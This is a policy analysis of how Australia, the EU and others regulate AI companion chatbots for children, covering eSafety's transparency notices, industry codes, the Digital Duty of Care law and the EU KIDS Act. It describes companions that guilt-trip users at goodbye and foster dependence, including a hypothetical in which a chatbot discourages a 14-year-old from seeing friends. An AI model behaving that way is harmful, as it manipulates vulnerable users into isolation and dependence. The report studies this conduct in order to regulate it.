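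500 × 5 × A$330 = A$825,000

The unit has since risen in value. Judging by the penalties quoted in *Digital Duty of Care*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Mallesons, the maximum is now about A$900,000. The A$49.5 million figure given in some accounts applies to breaches of Australia's binding industry codes.

In practice, fines have been far smaller and hard to collect. The eSafety Commissioner's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), prepared for a parliamentary hearing, gives two examples. The messaging service Telegram answered an earlier notice 160 days late and did not pay the resulting fine of A$957,780, or about A$6,000 a day. X also did not pay a fine of A$610,500 over its response to a 2023 notice. eSafety took X to court in December 2023, and the case was still running in April 2026.

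### Why these four companies

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent one-off notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to describe their practices between 1 July and 30 September 2025. All four answered, and eSafety published a summary on 24 March 2026.

The four companies differ greatly in reach. In eSafety's later survey of 1,950 children, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% had used Chai, 0.4% (about eight children) had used Chub AI and 0.3% (about six) had used Nomi. eSafety says that sending a company a notice did not mean it considered that company worse than its competitors.

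eSafety did not include ChatGPT or Grok. The eSafety Commissioner's brief explains that four recipients is generally appropriate, because a larger number would delay the review and the report. That is a sensible practical reason, but it meant that the notices missed the general-purpose assistants in which far more children confide.

### What the companies disclosed

The table shows what the companies reported for July to September 2025. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses.

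| | Character.AI | Nomi | Chai | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | App store rating or stated age | App store rating or stated age | App store rating or stated age | App store rating or stated age |
| Action on users below its minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension |
| Response to self-harm prompts | Pointed users to help | No referral to help | No referral, according to eSafety | Did not detect them |
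| Self-harm checks on users' messages | All models | Half of models | Some models, none on 22% | None |
| Self-harm checks on the AI's replies | All relevant models | Some models | All relevant models it hosted itself | None |
| Safety staff | 37 | None dedicated, 7 staff in total | 6.5 | None dedicated |
| Red-teaming | All models | Some models | All models | Some models |

Age assurance was the clearest failure. A child could give a false date of birth, and Apple's App Store checked ages only if parental controls were on.

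Character.AI was the only company that eSafety credited with directing users to help when they wrote about self-harm. It did this when a message matched a list of terms, which would probably miss a euphemism such as Sewell Setzer's message that he would "come home" to his character. For under-18s, Character.AI also ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the characters' replies.

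eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support in response to self-harm. But Chai said that when someone showed an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and offered "resources and de-escalation". Chai was introducing a new system for redirecting such messages, so the two statements may describe different stages of that change.

Nomi argued that a well-trained language model can recognise distress and respond with empathy. An empathetic reply may comfort someone, but it does not replace a referral to a crisis service. Nomi also had no separate tool to check for self-harm in the messages users sent to its proprietary model.

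Chub AI had the fewest safeguards against self-harm, but it said that it reported child sexual abuse images found in prompts to the authorities and deleted the accounts. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported such material to the authorities. When people repeatedly asked for it, Nomi suspended them for only seven days, which eSafety considered inadequate.

The percentages in the table are shares of models, not of conversations. A company might have six models but send 95% of its chats to one of them. If it checked only the other five, it could report checks on 83% of its models while checking 5% of its chats. Nomi's main proprietary model was among those without some checks, so the gaps may have affected a larger share of conversations than of models.

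eSafety's own figures for Nomi are also inconsistent. Its text says that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, but the description of its chart says that Nomi *did* check them on 17% and not on the other 83%.

### Answers that nobody tested

eSafety did not run technical tests to verify the companies' answers. It also asked how often their detection tools made mistakes, and none of the four gave a numerical error rate. Chub AI had no such figures, and Nomi had stopped recording some of them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, while Character.AI said that it monitored its tools in other ways. The table therefore shows which safeguards the companies said they had, not how well they worked.

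In AMI's *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025), Inman Grant says an unnamed companion company told eSafety it was blocking under-18s in Australia. When eSafety tested the block, it found that the company had a guide showing young people how to get around it with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. eSafety later reported that Chub AI had advised Australians who searched for some restricted companions to use a VPN.

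Inman Grant now wants regulators to have stronger powers to examine AI systems for themselves. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she argued in November 2026 that companies' policies and assurances can't establish whether their safeguards work. The same criticism applies to her own office's report on companions, but the report is still useful for what companies admitted. A company has little reason to falsely say it lacks safety staff, so its admissions are more credible than its claims to have safeguards.

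### Why the counts of reports aren't rates of harm

eSafety also asked how many reports of harmful material each company had received and confirmed as breaches of its terms of service. These are worldwide figures for the same three months.

| Confirmed reports | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not covered by its terms | 0 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
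| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not covered by its terms | 2 |

Character.AI had many more users than the others, and eSafety didn't publish the user numbers needed to calculate rates, so the disclosures don't show whether Character.AI was the most dangerous of the four or Nomi the safest.

Even reports per user would be misleading, because the companies had different rules. Chub AI's terms of service did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit the promotion of self-harm, so it had no breaches of either kind to confirm. The 47 reports it received about child abuse material all concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, outside experts who alert companies to harmful content.

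A report also requires someone to notice the problem, want to report it and know how. Most companion chats are private, so the user is often the only person who could report a problem, and they may have asked for the material or be too distressed to complain. Suppose 1,000 people on each of two services receive messages encouraging self-harm. If 10% report it on one service and 1% on the other, the first will have 100 reports and the second 10, although the harm is the same.

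Finally, someone at the company has to confirm each report. Character.AI had 16 moderators, and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. A company that improves its reporting button and hires more moderators will probably record more breaches, even if its service becomes safer.

### What changed, and whether the notices caused it

All four services made changes around the time of the notices or afterwards. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk* calls these changes positive developments. In its brief for Parliament, the regulator says more generally that transparency notices "drive change". The timing supports that claim more for some of the changes than for others.

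Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before eSafety sent the notice, so the notice can't have caused the withdrawal. Pressure from eSafety is still a plausible explanation, because eSafety had already been in contact with the company about protecting children, and Chub AI left Australia in particular. eSafety sent the notice anyway, partly because the company might return.

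Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. eSafety says the company also ended chat for Australian under-18s at about that time, although Character.AI had announced the policy in October 2025 with a November deadline. That announcement came shortly after the notices, but it was not specific to Australia. American families were also suing the company, including over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old user. Those lawsuits probably gave Character.AI a stronger reason than eSafety's notices to change the product for all children.

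Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March 2026, it no longer offered free access in Australia. Binding rules on age-restricted material took effect for AI companions the next day, so they explain the timing better than the notices, which eSafety sent almost five months earlier. A paywall may put off children who can't pay, but it doesn't check age, so a teenager with a bank card could still subscribe. Adults who can't afford the subscription also lose access.

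Nomi promised "further age assurance functionality". It also gave each companion a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm. Chai began to redirect some harmful prompts and improved its reporting system. The notices may have had more influence on these smaller changes, because the changes address weaknesses the companies had just had to describe. But the companies also knew binding rules were coming. eSafety did not test whether the new measures worked.

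A better test would compare these four companies with similar ones that faced the same rules but received no notice. If Replika and other rivals made the same changes in the same months, the notices probably had little effect.

### Hardly anything about dependence

The notices focused on sexual content, child abuse material and self-harm, which eSafety defines to include suicide and eating disorders. A company can look for these harms in individual messages. Dependence is harder to detect this way, because each message in an unhealthy relationship may be harmless on its own.

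eSafety did ask a few questions that bear on dependence. It asked whether companies reminded users that they were talking to an AI, told them how long they had been chatting, or suggested that they seek help elsewhere. Character.AI notified under-18s after an hour on the service. eSafety found no robust measures of this kind at the other three.

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, the use of software to judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. None of the four companies used it, though Character.AI was developing a system to detect distress. Chai called sentiment analysis "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it instead tried to identify what the user wanted from the conversation. Chai has a point, since a horror story is full of negative language. Deng and colleagues similarly found that a filter for risky content flagged healthy users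 more often than vulnerable ones.

Sentiment analysis might help a company notice someone in distress, but it would be a poor test of dependence. Owen could spend five hours a night with Iris and miss every football match without writing anything sad. To notice a problem, the company would have to look at how his use had changed over several months and ask what he had given up.

Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they fine-tuned their models on users' past conversations. This is relevant to the theory that training for approval makes chatbots hard to leave. eSafety reported whether the companies filtered harmful material out of this data, but not whether they also trained the models to keep people talking or had checked how that affected users.

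This gap is surprising because Inman Grant had already spoken about dependence. At a conference in October 2025, she said eSafety had begun hearing around a year earlier about children in their fifth and sixth years of school spending five to six hours a day with chatbots. School nurses had told her office that some of the children believed they were in romantic relationships and "couldn't stop". When the report came out, she said companions were "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds".

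At the same conference, according to AMI, she cited research suggesting that 37% of young people in romantic or similar relationships with AI companions had experienced guilt-tripping or manipulation when they said goodbye. The figure appears to come from De Freitas's audit, which counted manipulative replies to simulated goodbyes, not young people who had received such replies.

The Expectations seem broad enough for eSafety to ask about dependence, since according to the eSafety Commissioner's guidance they cover harms to Australians' online safety generally, including from lawful material and activity. A future notice could ask what share of users chat for more than three hours a day or late into the night, and how often companions send the first message. It could also ask how companions respond when users say goodbye, and whether the company has studied what happens to its heaviest users.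 At least some of this information exists, since Character.AI's chief executive gave a court the average time that people spent on the service.

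## Australia's age-restricted material codes and digital duty of care

The transparency notices required four companies to describe their safeguards but not to add any. Binding rules have followed in two stages. Industry codes on age-restricted material have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026, and on 25 November Parliament passed a broader law that creates a digital duty of care. The codes cover harmful content, while the new law also covers chatbots that make a child emotionally dependent on them.

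### What the codes require

Industry bodies drafted the codes, and eSafety registered six of them on 9 September 2025, which made them legally enforceable, according to AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025). At the time, eSafety called chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children, as reported in The Star's *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025).

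The codes restrict children's access to pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They cover AI companions as well as general-purpose assistants that can produce such material, so they apply to the products most children confide in.

A company can comply by stopping its chatbot from producing restricted material for anyone, or by checking users' ages and offering the material only to adults. The first option is better for privacy because nobody has to show identification or have their face scanned, but the company never learns which of its users are children. The codes also require services to direct people to crisis support when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. In 2025, eSafety credited only one of the four notified companies, Character.AI, with doing this.

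The maximum penalty for a company is usually given as A$49.5 million, which is five times 30,000 penalty units at A$330 each. At the current unit value of A$364, it would be about A$54.6 million. As of early December 2026, eSafety does not appear to have fined or sued an AI companion company under the codes.

Full compliance with the codes would still leave much of the problem of dependence unaddressed. A companion chatbot could tell a 14-year-old every night that nobody else understands her and would probably still comply, as long as it avoided sex, violence and self-harm.

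### A draft written for feeds

In June 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued for adding chatbots to Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. According to Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under 16 social media ban* (2026), the government rejected a blanket ban on teenagers using chatbots, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said existing laws already protected young people from harm from AI.

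The government was also preparing a general law on online harm. The exposure draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 8 September, proposed requiring online services to ensure a "safe online environment" as far as reasonably practicable. To decide what was practicable, a company would weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it and the effect on privacy.

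Each company would have to write a risk assessment at least once a year, and another before any change that could introduce new risks. The second requirement suits AI companions because a company can change a character overnight. Under such a rule, Luka would have had to consider how users might react before it removed erotic role-play from Replika, and OpenAI would have had to assess the sycophantic update to ChatGPT before releasing it.

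But the draft's list of risky design features came from social media. It included recommendation systems, endless feeds, like and follower counts, and disappearing posts, as well as some of these features when only account holders can use them. Social media services would have to switch them off for under-16s, and every service would have to protect children from harms associated with them.

Parts of the draft's list could arguably have applied to companion chatbots. The draft defined an endless feed to include one that gains material "in response to the end-user's input", which comes close to describing a chat. It defined a recommendation system as one that selects material using information linked to the user's account, which is similar to what a companion's memory does. The list was also open-ended. But nothing on it resembled a chatbot that says it is lonely or resists when the user says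 goodbye, and a company could reasonably have doubted that the drafters had companions in mind.

The government revised the draft before introducing the bill in October. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that the revisions removed the minister's power to add new harms by regulation and created a category of "excluded" material, which services have no duty to suppress. This category includes journalism, academic research, public health information and entertainment such as film and television.

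Much of the new law might not apply to a companion's messages if they fall under the entertainment exclusion. Chai described its service to eSafety as fiction storytelling, and in court Character.AI has compared its characters to those in video games. A court would probably resist treating companion messages as entertainment, because that would defeat the purpose of the chatbot clause that the House added later, but a company facing a large fine has a strong incentive to argue for it.

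### The Chaney amendment

On 27 October the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that stories of people "identifying a chatbot, a non-person as their best friend" should be a wake-up call for parliament. The next day the House of Representatives passed the bill with an amendment from Chaney that the government had accepted. The amendment covers a chatbot's "material or conduct" if it meets two conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia's House Passes Duty of Care Bill* (2026), which relies on a Guardian report. It must simulate emotional intimacy, and it must also encourage a child to depend on the chatbot, or foster that dependence, as a substitute for relationships with people.

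Some coverage made the amendment sound much broader. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* described a ban on chatbots that seek intimacy with users, without limiting it to children or to dependence. The amendment adds one kind of chatbot behaviour to the harms from which services must protect children. It does not stop children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

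The Senate changed the bill again before it passed. Press accounts of those changes mention larger fines, a right to sue and a revised definition of hostility towards women, but no change to the chatbot clause. The House wording of that clause is therefore probably final, and the analysis below assumes that it is.

| Words | What they seem to require | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "material or conduct" | A message, or a pattern such as contacting the child first | Whether the company's own design choices count as conduct |
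| "simulates emotional intimacy" | Expressions of affection, longing or a special bond | How much warmth is too much |
| "encourages or fosters" | Urging dependence, or helping it to grow | Whether the child must actually become dependent |
| "a child's dependence on it" | Reliance by someone under 18 | Where attachment ends and dependence begins |
| "in place of human relationships" | The chatbot takes the place of people | Whether this includes a child who has no friends to lose |

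Because "and" joins the two halves of the clause, it should apply only to a chatbot that meets both conditions. An affectionate chatbot that keeps encouraging a child to see her friends should fall outside it, because it does not foster dependence in place of people. A cold but useful assistant that a child consults about everything should also fall outside it, because it does not simulate intimacy. The second case is less reassuring than it looks, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing their emotional lives with an AI increased people's reliance on it more than its warmth did.

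"Encourages" and "fosters" probably set different tests. A single message can encourage dependence even if the child ignores it. Fostering suggests a gradual process that would be visible only over weeks of messages. If either is enough, eSafety would not have to prove that a particular child became dependent, which would be difficult because psychologists have no agreed way to tell.

The phrase "in place of human relationships" is close to what researchers call social displacement. Read narrowly, it would cover only a child who gives up existing relationships. A wider reading would include a child who might have made friends if the chatbot had not met that need first. The wider reading fits the purpose better, because the loneliest children are among those most at risk. But it is awkward for a company to apply to children who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, since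 for some of them the chatbot may not be replacing any human contact.

### One Saturday with Iris

Suppose Maya, who is 14, uses Iris, the same companion as Owen. She tells Iris that two girls from school have invited her to the cinema on Saturday and that she is nervous. Iris replies that it had been looking forward to spending Saturday with her, that it gets lonely when she is away, and that those girls will never know her the way it does.

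This reply seems to meet every part of the clause. Iris simulates intimacy by claiming to feel lonely and to know Maya uniquely well. The reply also gives Maya a reason to stay with the app and puts Iris in competition with two possible friends. If the message encouraged Maya not to go to the cinema, it should not matter whether she goes anyway.

If Iris instead says that it will miss her, but that she should go and tell it about the film afterwards, the intimacy is just as simulated, and the invitation to report back may even strengthen her attachment. But the last part of the clause is not met, because Iris is helping her to see people.

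In a third, much harder version, Iris never mentions Maya's friends. It is affectionate and available every evening, and after four months Maya has stopped accepting invitations. No single message encourages her to withdraw, so the case would have to rest on the word "fosters". eSafety would need to look at the whole conversation history and consider whether Maya withdrew because of Iris or for another reason, such as her friends being unkind to her. This version is probably the most common of the three, and the one that a filter checking messages one at a time would miss.

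Even the first reply would not necessarily put the company in breach. The law requires a service to protect children from listed harms. The draft required only reasonably practicable steps, while Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the passed bill as requiring services to "take appropriate action". The law should therefore treat one bad message that got past a well-tested safeguard differently from a character instructed to be jealous.

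The company also has to know, or assume, that Maya is a child. If it complied with the codes by removing restricted material for everyone, it may never have checked users' ages. It would then have to start checking or give all users the version of Iris that is safe for a 14-year-old.

### What covers vulnerable adults

The Chaney amendment does not protect Owen, who is 26. If Iris sent him the reply it sent Maya and he skipped football because of it, the clause would not apply. For an 18-year-old who had become dependent on a companion at 15, it would cover only what happened before they turned 18.

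Adults get some protection from the law's other list, of "seriously harmful" material and conduct, which applies to people of any age. In the September draft, this list included anything that encourages or instructs someone to consider suicide, take their own life or harm themselves. According to The Point, the later bill still lists encouraging self-harm. The list would cover a companion that urged a suicidal man to kill himself. The draft's exemption for lawful private communications would probably not help the company, because a chatbot is not an adult and the exemption covered only exchanges "solely between consenting adults".

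The list does not obviously cover the other ways chatbots may harm adults. The draft put material that promotes disordered eating on the children's list only. Neither list mentioned delusions, so ChatGPT's messages to the woman who believed she could contact her dead brother would probably have fallen outside both, unless they encouraged self-harm or a crime.

The draft also let the minister require "user empowerment tools", which give people of any age control over how a service's design features work. The most obvious example is a way to switch off an algorithmic feed. In principle, the minister could also require companions to let users turn off unprompted messages or expressions of sadness at goodbyes. Owen might use such a setting in the autumn, while he is still content, but he may be very unlikely to use it by winter.

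Treating adults differently is defensible. An adult may prefer a romantic chatbot to dating, and a ban would override that private choice based on evidence that shows little average harm. But the clause could have covered adults in narrower circumstances, such as when a company keeps using these tactics on someone who has said they want to stop.

### When the new law starts and the codes end

Under the September draft, the duty would have started one year after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. If the Act keeps that timetable, the duty cannot start before late November 2027.

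The codes will probably remain in force until the duty of care begins. The draft law provided for their repeal on that day, and Information Age reports that the law as passed supersedes them. Mallesons notes that the draft also replaced the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are the basis for the transparency notices. eSafety would instead gain new powers to demand information and require regular transparency reports.

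The change could lose the codes' requirement that chatbot companies direct people in crisis to support. The draft required companies to protect people from material that *encourages* suicide, and a chatbot that answers a suicidal message kindly but mentions no helpline has not encouraged suicide. Nomi described roughly that approach to eSafety. A careful risk assessment should identify the missing referral as a danger, but a company could dispute a general duty more easily than a specific rule.

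Under the draft, eSafety could make the duty more specific by publishing non-binding guidelines to help companies, or by ordering a company that seemed to be in breach to take particular steps. For example, it might order a companion service to stop its characters from pleading with children who say goodnight.

The draft also provided for approved researchers to access companies' data. If this includes companion chats or usage records, with proper protection for the people in them, researchers could use it to answer some of the questions that surveys and trials have left open. For example, they could see whether a child's late-night use rose before or after the child began to describe losing friends.

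The draft let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or that few Australians use, and this exemption deserves attention when the rules are final. Wells has said that low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website, will not be covered (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). That is sensible, but the draft's second ground would also allow an exemption for a small companion app with weak safeguards. Nomi, for example, had very few users among the children eSafety surveyed.

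### Fines and the right to sue

The law firm Lander & Rogers, in Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*, put the draft's maximum penalty at more than A$21.84 million per breach. Later reports give about A$109 million. The difference seems to come from the usual multiplication by five for companies:

60,000 × 5 × A$364 = A$109.2 million

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* gives the same figure for the bill introduced in October. The government's deal with the Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, then added an alternative maximum of 5% of global revenue. The percentage is presumably meant to apply when it is the larger of the two, since the Greens speak of multi-billion-dollar fines.

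The penalty of 5 per cent of global revenue exceeds the fixed maximum only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, such as Meta or Google, and not for a typical companion company. Character.AI's subscriptions and advertising brought in about US$5.3 million in August 2026, or roughly A$90 million a year at that rate. Five per cent of that would be about A$4.5 million, while the fixed maximum is more than the company's annual revenue. A court would rarely impose the maximum, and Australia has struggled to collect even modest fines from foreign companies. But a small company might well decide that its Australian users are not worth the risk.

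The Greens also secured a private right of action, which was not in the September draft. It lets people sue for damages when a service breaches its duty. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University whom So quotes, says it gives people a clearer way to seek compensation than relying on the regulator. Most accounts describe it as a right to sue social media companies, but Information Age says it extends to AI.

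A family using this right would still face most of the difficulties in the American lawsuits, including having to show that the company breached its duty and that the breach, rather than an existing illness or trouble at school, caused the harm. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, refers to claims for "recognised psychological harm". Australian negligence law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness. If courts apply the same standard here, dependence alone would not be enough, because neither diagnostic manual includes it. Maya's parents could claim if she developed depression, but perhaps not if the only harm was losing two friends and her Saturdays for a year.

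In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, a submission from the US think tank ITIF, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) warned that a private right of action would lead to frivolous lawsuits. That is a fair worry when a law's terms are as vague as "dependence". But plaintiffs would have to prove both a breach and an injury, which should discourage many weak claims, and eSafety can't pursue every serious one.

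### Is the law too vague, and does it threaten speech?

The Coalition, the main conservative opposition, objected to the bill from the start. In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, it argued that protecting children should not give politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech" and criticised the power the bill left to the minister. The government then removed the minister's power to add harms, but the Coalition and One Nation still voted against the bill in the House. Opponents called the bill "Orwellian". In the Senate, the Coalition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm".

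Civil liberties groups were more worried about censorship by companies than by ministers. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties argued that the duty would delegate censorship to private companies, which would remove legitimate expression to avoid fines. Mallesons also said the duty might have a chilling effect on speech.

Wells strongly denied the charge of censorship and told opponents to propose an amendment, "not a slogan". When critics attacked the provisions on hostility towards women, she said these were "not about disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion" but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred and violence. The list of excluded material is a more concrete answer, because it protects journalism and research whatever the minister intends.

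eSafety also rejected the warning about chilled speech. According to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, it argued that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. The point is presumably that a company that profits from people's posts and conversations has good reason not to remove more of them than it must.

This is a better answer for a large social network than for a companion company. Meta would lose a great deal by driving away Australians, but Chub AI has already left the country, and Chai stopped offering free access just before the codes took effect. An overcautious companion company is likely to block all teenagers or make its characters colder towards everyone. Some children would be better off. Others might lose a place to ask about things they can't yet discuss at home, which could matter particularly to sexually diverse teenagers,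 who are especially likely to use companions.

The complaint that the chatbot clause is vague is stronger than the complaint that it is censorship. Few people would defend a company's freedom to have a chatbot tell a 14-year-old that her friends don't understand her. But a company trying to comply has to decide how much affection counts as intimacy and how much reliance counts as dependence, and researchers themselves disagree about the second question. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), also examined whether the central duty was clear enough.

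A law needs some vagueness to keep up with new products. If it only banned a fixed list of phrases, a company could easily comply while its model conveyed neediness in other ways. Others thought the bill too narrow. According to an analysis published by UTS (2026), the draft would not in practice cover risks to elections or media freedom, which comparable European law does cover.

Guidelines could remove much of the uncertainty without narrowing the law. eSafety could say, for instance, that a companion should answer a child's goodbye with a plain goodbye, should not claim to suffer in the child's absence, and should not disparage the child's friends or family. A company can test for these behaviours before release, as De Freitas and colleagues did from outside with a list of prepared farewells. Guidance on slow withdrawal, as in Maya's third case, will be harder to write because eSafety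 would have to specify what change in a child's use over several months should prompt a company to act, and nobody yet has good evidence for where to set that threshold.

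## Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Australia's parliament added the Chaney amendment on chatbots to a law that the government had drafted mainly for social media. The European Commission has proposed a separate article for chatbots, and China has issued rules that deal only with AI that simulates a person. The United Kingdom still relies on a 2023 law written largely for social media and search engines.

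### What the EU KIDS Act would require

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own with certain social media and video services. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use.

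Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the main duties in Article 14:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier chats, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
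- A social network, video service or game may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

The same duties apply to companions and general chatbots, so a company could not avoid them by calling its companion an assistant. This is sensible because children use general-purpose assistants much more widely than products sold as companions.

The duties also apply to every user unless the provider has established through age assurance that the person is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). A company that never checked ages would have to give an adult like Owen the version of Iris designed for a minor. Companies that want to sell adults a companion with a memory would therefore have a strong reason to check. An EU official told reporters that chatbots could infer a person's age from their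 behaviour or card details, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The proposal seems narrower than that, since a chatbot could still be friendly to a child, and perhaps even play a friend, in a way unlikely to create dependence.

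### Younger children and their parents

The proposal would generally ban under-13s from having social media accounts but let them use chatbots if a parent enabled and controlled access. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions this difference, using a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents.

Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. About 16% of all 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions, although most of these services do not allow children under 13. That is twice the share of Australian children in eSafety's survey who had *ever* used one, so the two surveys may have defined companions differently.

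Only 32% of the French parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI, and 42% said they had none. Parental controls can't do much for a child whose parents don't know about the app. They might still work if the app wouldn't start without a parent, but a child could give a false age, so this would depend on the age check.

The survey also found that 59% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Half of regular companion users felt negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire rightly notes that the first result does not measure addiction and that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

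### When a design is "likely" to create dependence

The word "likely" may be the hardest part of Article 14 to interpret. If 1% of the 14-year-olds who use a companion become dependent on it, a service with a million users of that age would have about 10,000 dependent children, even though any one child probably won't become dependent. The design is lawful if "likely" refers to the individual child, but should be unlawful if it refers to the service as a whole, because the design is almost certain to make some children dependent. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but it could make nearly any popular chatbot unlawful, because a few users in a million will become dependent on almost anything.

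Roeingh argues that the harm may also appear only over weeks or months of messages that each seem harmless, like Maya's slow withdrawal from her friends.

A provider could test some of this before release by sending the chatbot hundreds of prepared goodbyes, or by having another AI play a lonely teenager through months of simulated chats. These tests would show whether the chatbot pleads, claims to suffer or criticizes the teenager's friends, but not what happens to a real teenager, because a simulated one can't become dependent.

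Monitoring after release is therefore more likely to reveal slow harm, so the exemption for small firms is a serious weakness, because a small firm can have a great many users, including some of the least protected. The EU generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven staff, so it would probably be exempt if its finances were also modest.

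Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly mention how companies train their models. The words "system behaviors" should cover the warmth that training for approval can produce, even if nobody designed it. But a company could comply by instructing its model not to act needy while still rewarding the same tendencies in training. When a model relies on instructions, users can more easily persuade it to ignore them.

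### What a companion should forget

According to Roeingh, the proposal's reasons for limiting memory are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time (recital 32, an introductory paragraph).

The privacy reason is strong whether or not memory affects attachment. The evidence on attachment is weaker, since memory had mostly null effects on it in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The evidence that memory reinforces harmful patterns is somewhat stronger. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going, so starting afresh each day might interrupt that process.

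Losing the record of earlier conversations could also be dangerous. Suppose Maya tells Iris on Tuesday that she has thought about ending her life. On Wednesday she writes only that she feels calmer and has given her guitar to her cousin. Someone who knew what she said on Tuesday would be alarmed, because giving away possessions can be a warning sign of suicide. A chatbot with no record of that conversation might miss the sign and congratulate her on her generosity.

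The safety exception is meant for cases like this. A company could keep a separate note that Maya had disclosed suicidal thoughts, and use it only to check on her, show her a crisis line and respond more cautiously for some weeks. This would not require the character to remember her favourite song or her friends' names. It seems a good solution for an explicit disclosure, although the note would be among the most sensitive information the company held about her.

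The exception works less well for signs that emerge slowly. To notice that Maya has stopped mentioning her friends since September, the software would need a record of her ordinary chats from September. If the exception allows that, a company could justify keeping nearly everything on safety grounds. If it doesn't, the company can't detect the gradual withdrawal that the law is partly meant to prevent. A compromise would be to let the monitoring software analyse old chats but keep them from the model that writes the replies.

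Many companion apps show one continuous conversation that never formally ends, so the law would need to define when an "earlier" interaction is over. Otherwise a company could keep months of messages in a single chat and claim that nothing had been carried over. Memory would also be off only "by default". If children can turn it back on with one tap, many who are attached to a character will do so.

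On the day the rule takes effect, characters that minors had talked to for a year would all stop remembering them at once. Replika users grieved when a product change made their companions seem like different people, so companies should warn children in advance and perhaps phase the change in.

### How far the proposal has got

The EU KIDS Act is still a proposal, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must approve it before it becomes law. The public could comment until 26 November, and the Commission will summarise the responses for both institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. National ministers discussed the proposal in Brussels on 20 November, and Luxembourg's minister called for its swift adoption, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework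 as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026).

The European Parliament may want stricter limits. In an earlier, non-binding resolution, it proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, or 13 with parental consent, according to Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

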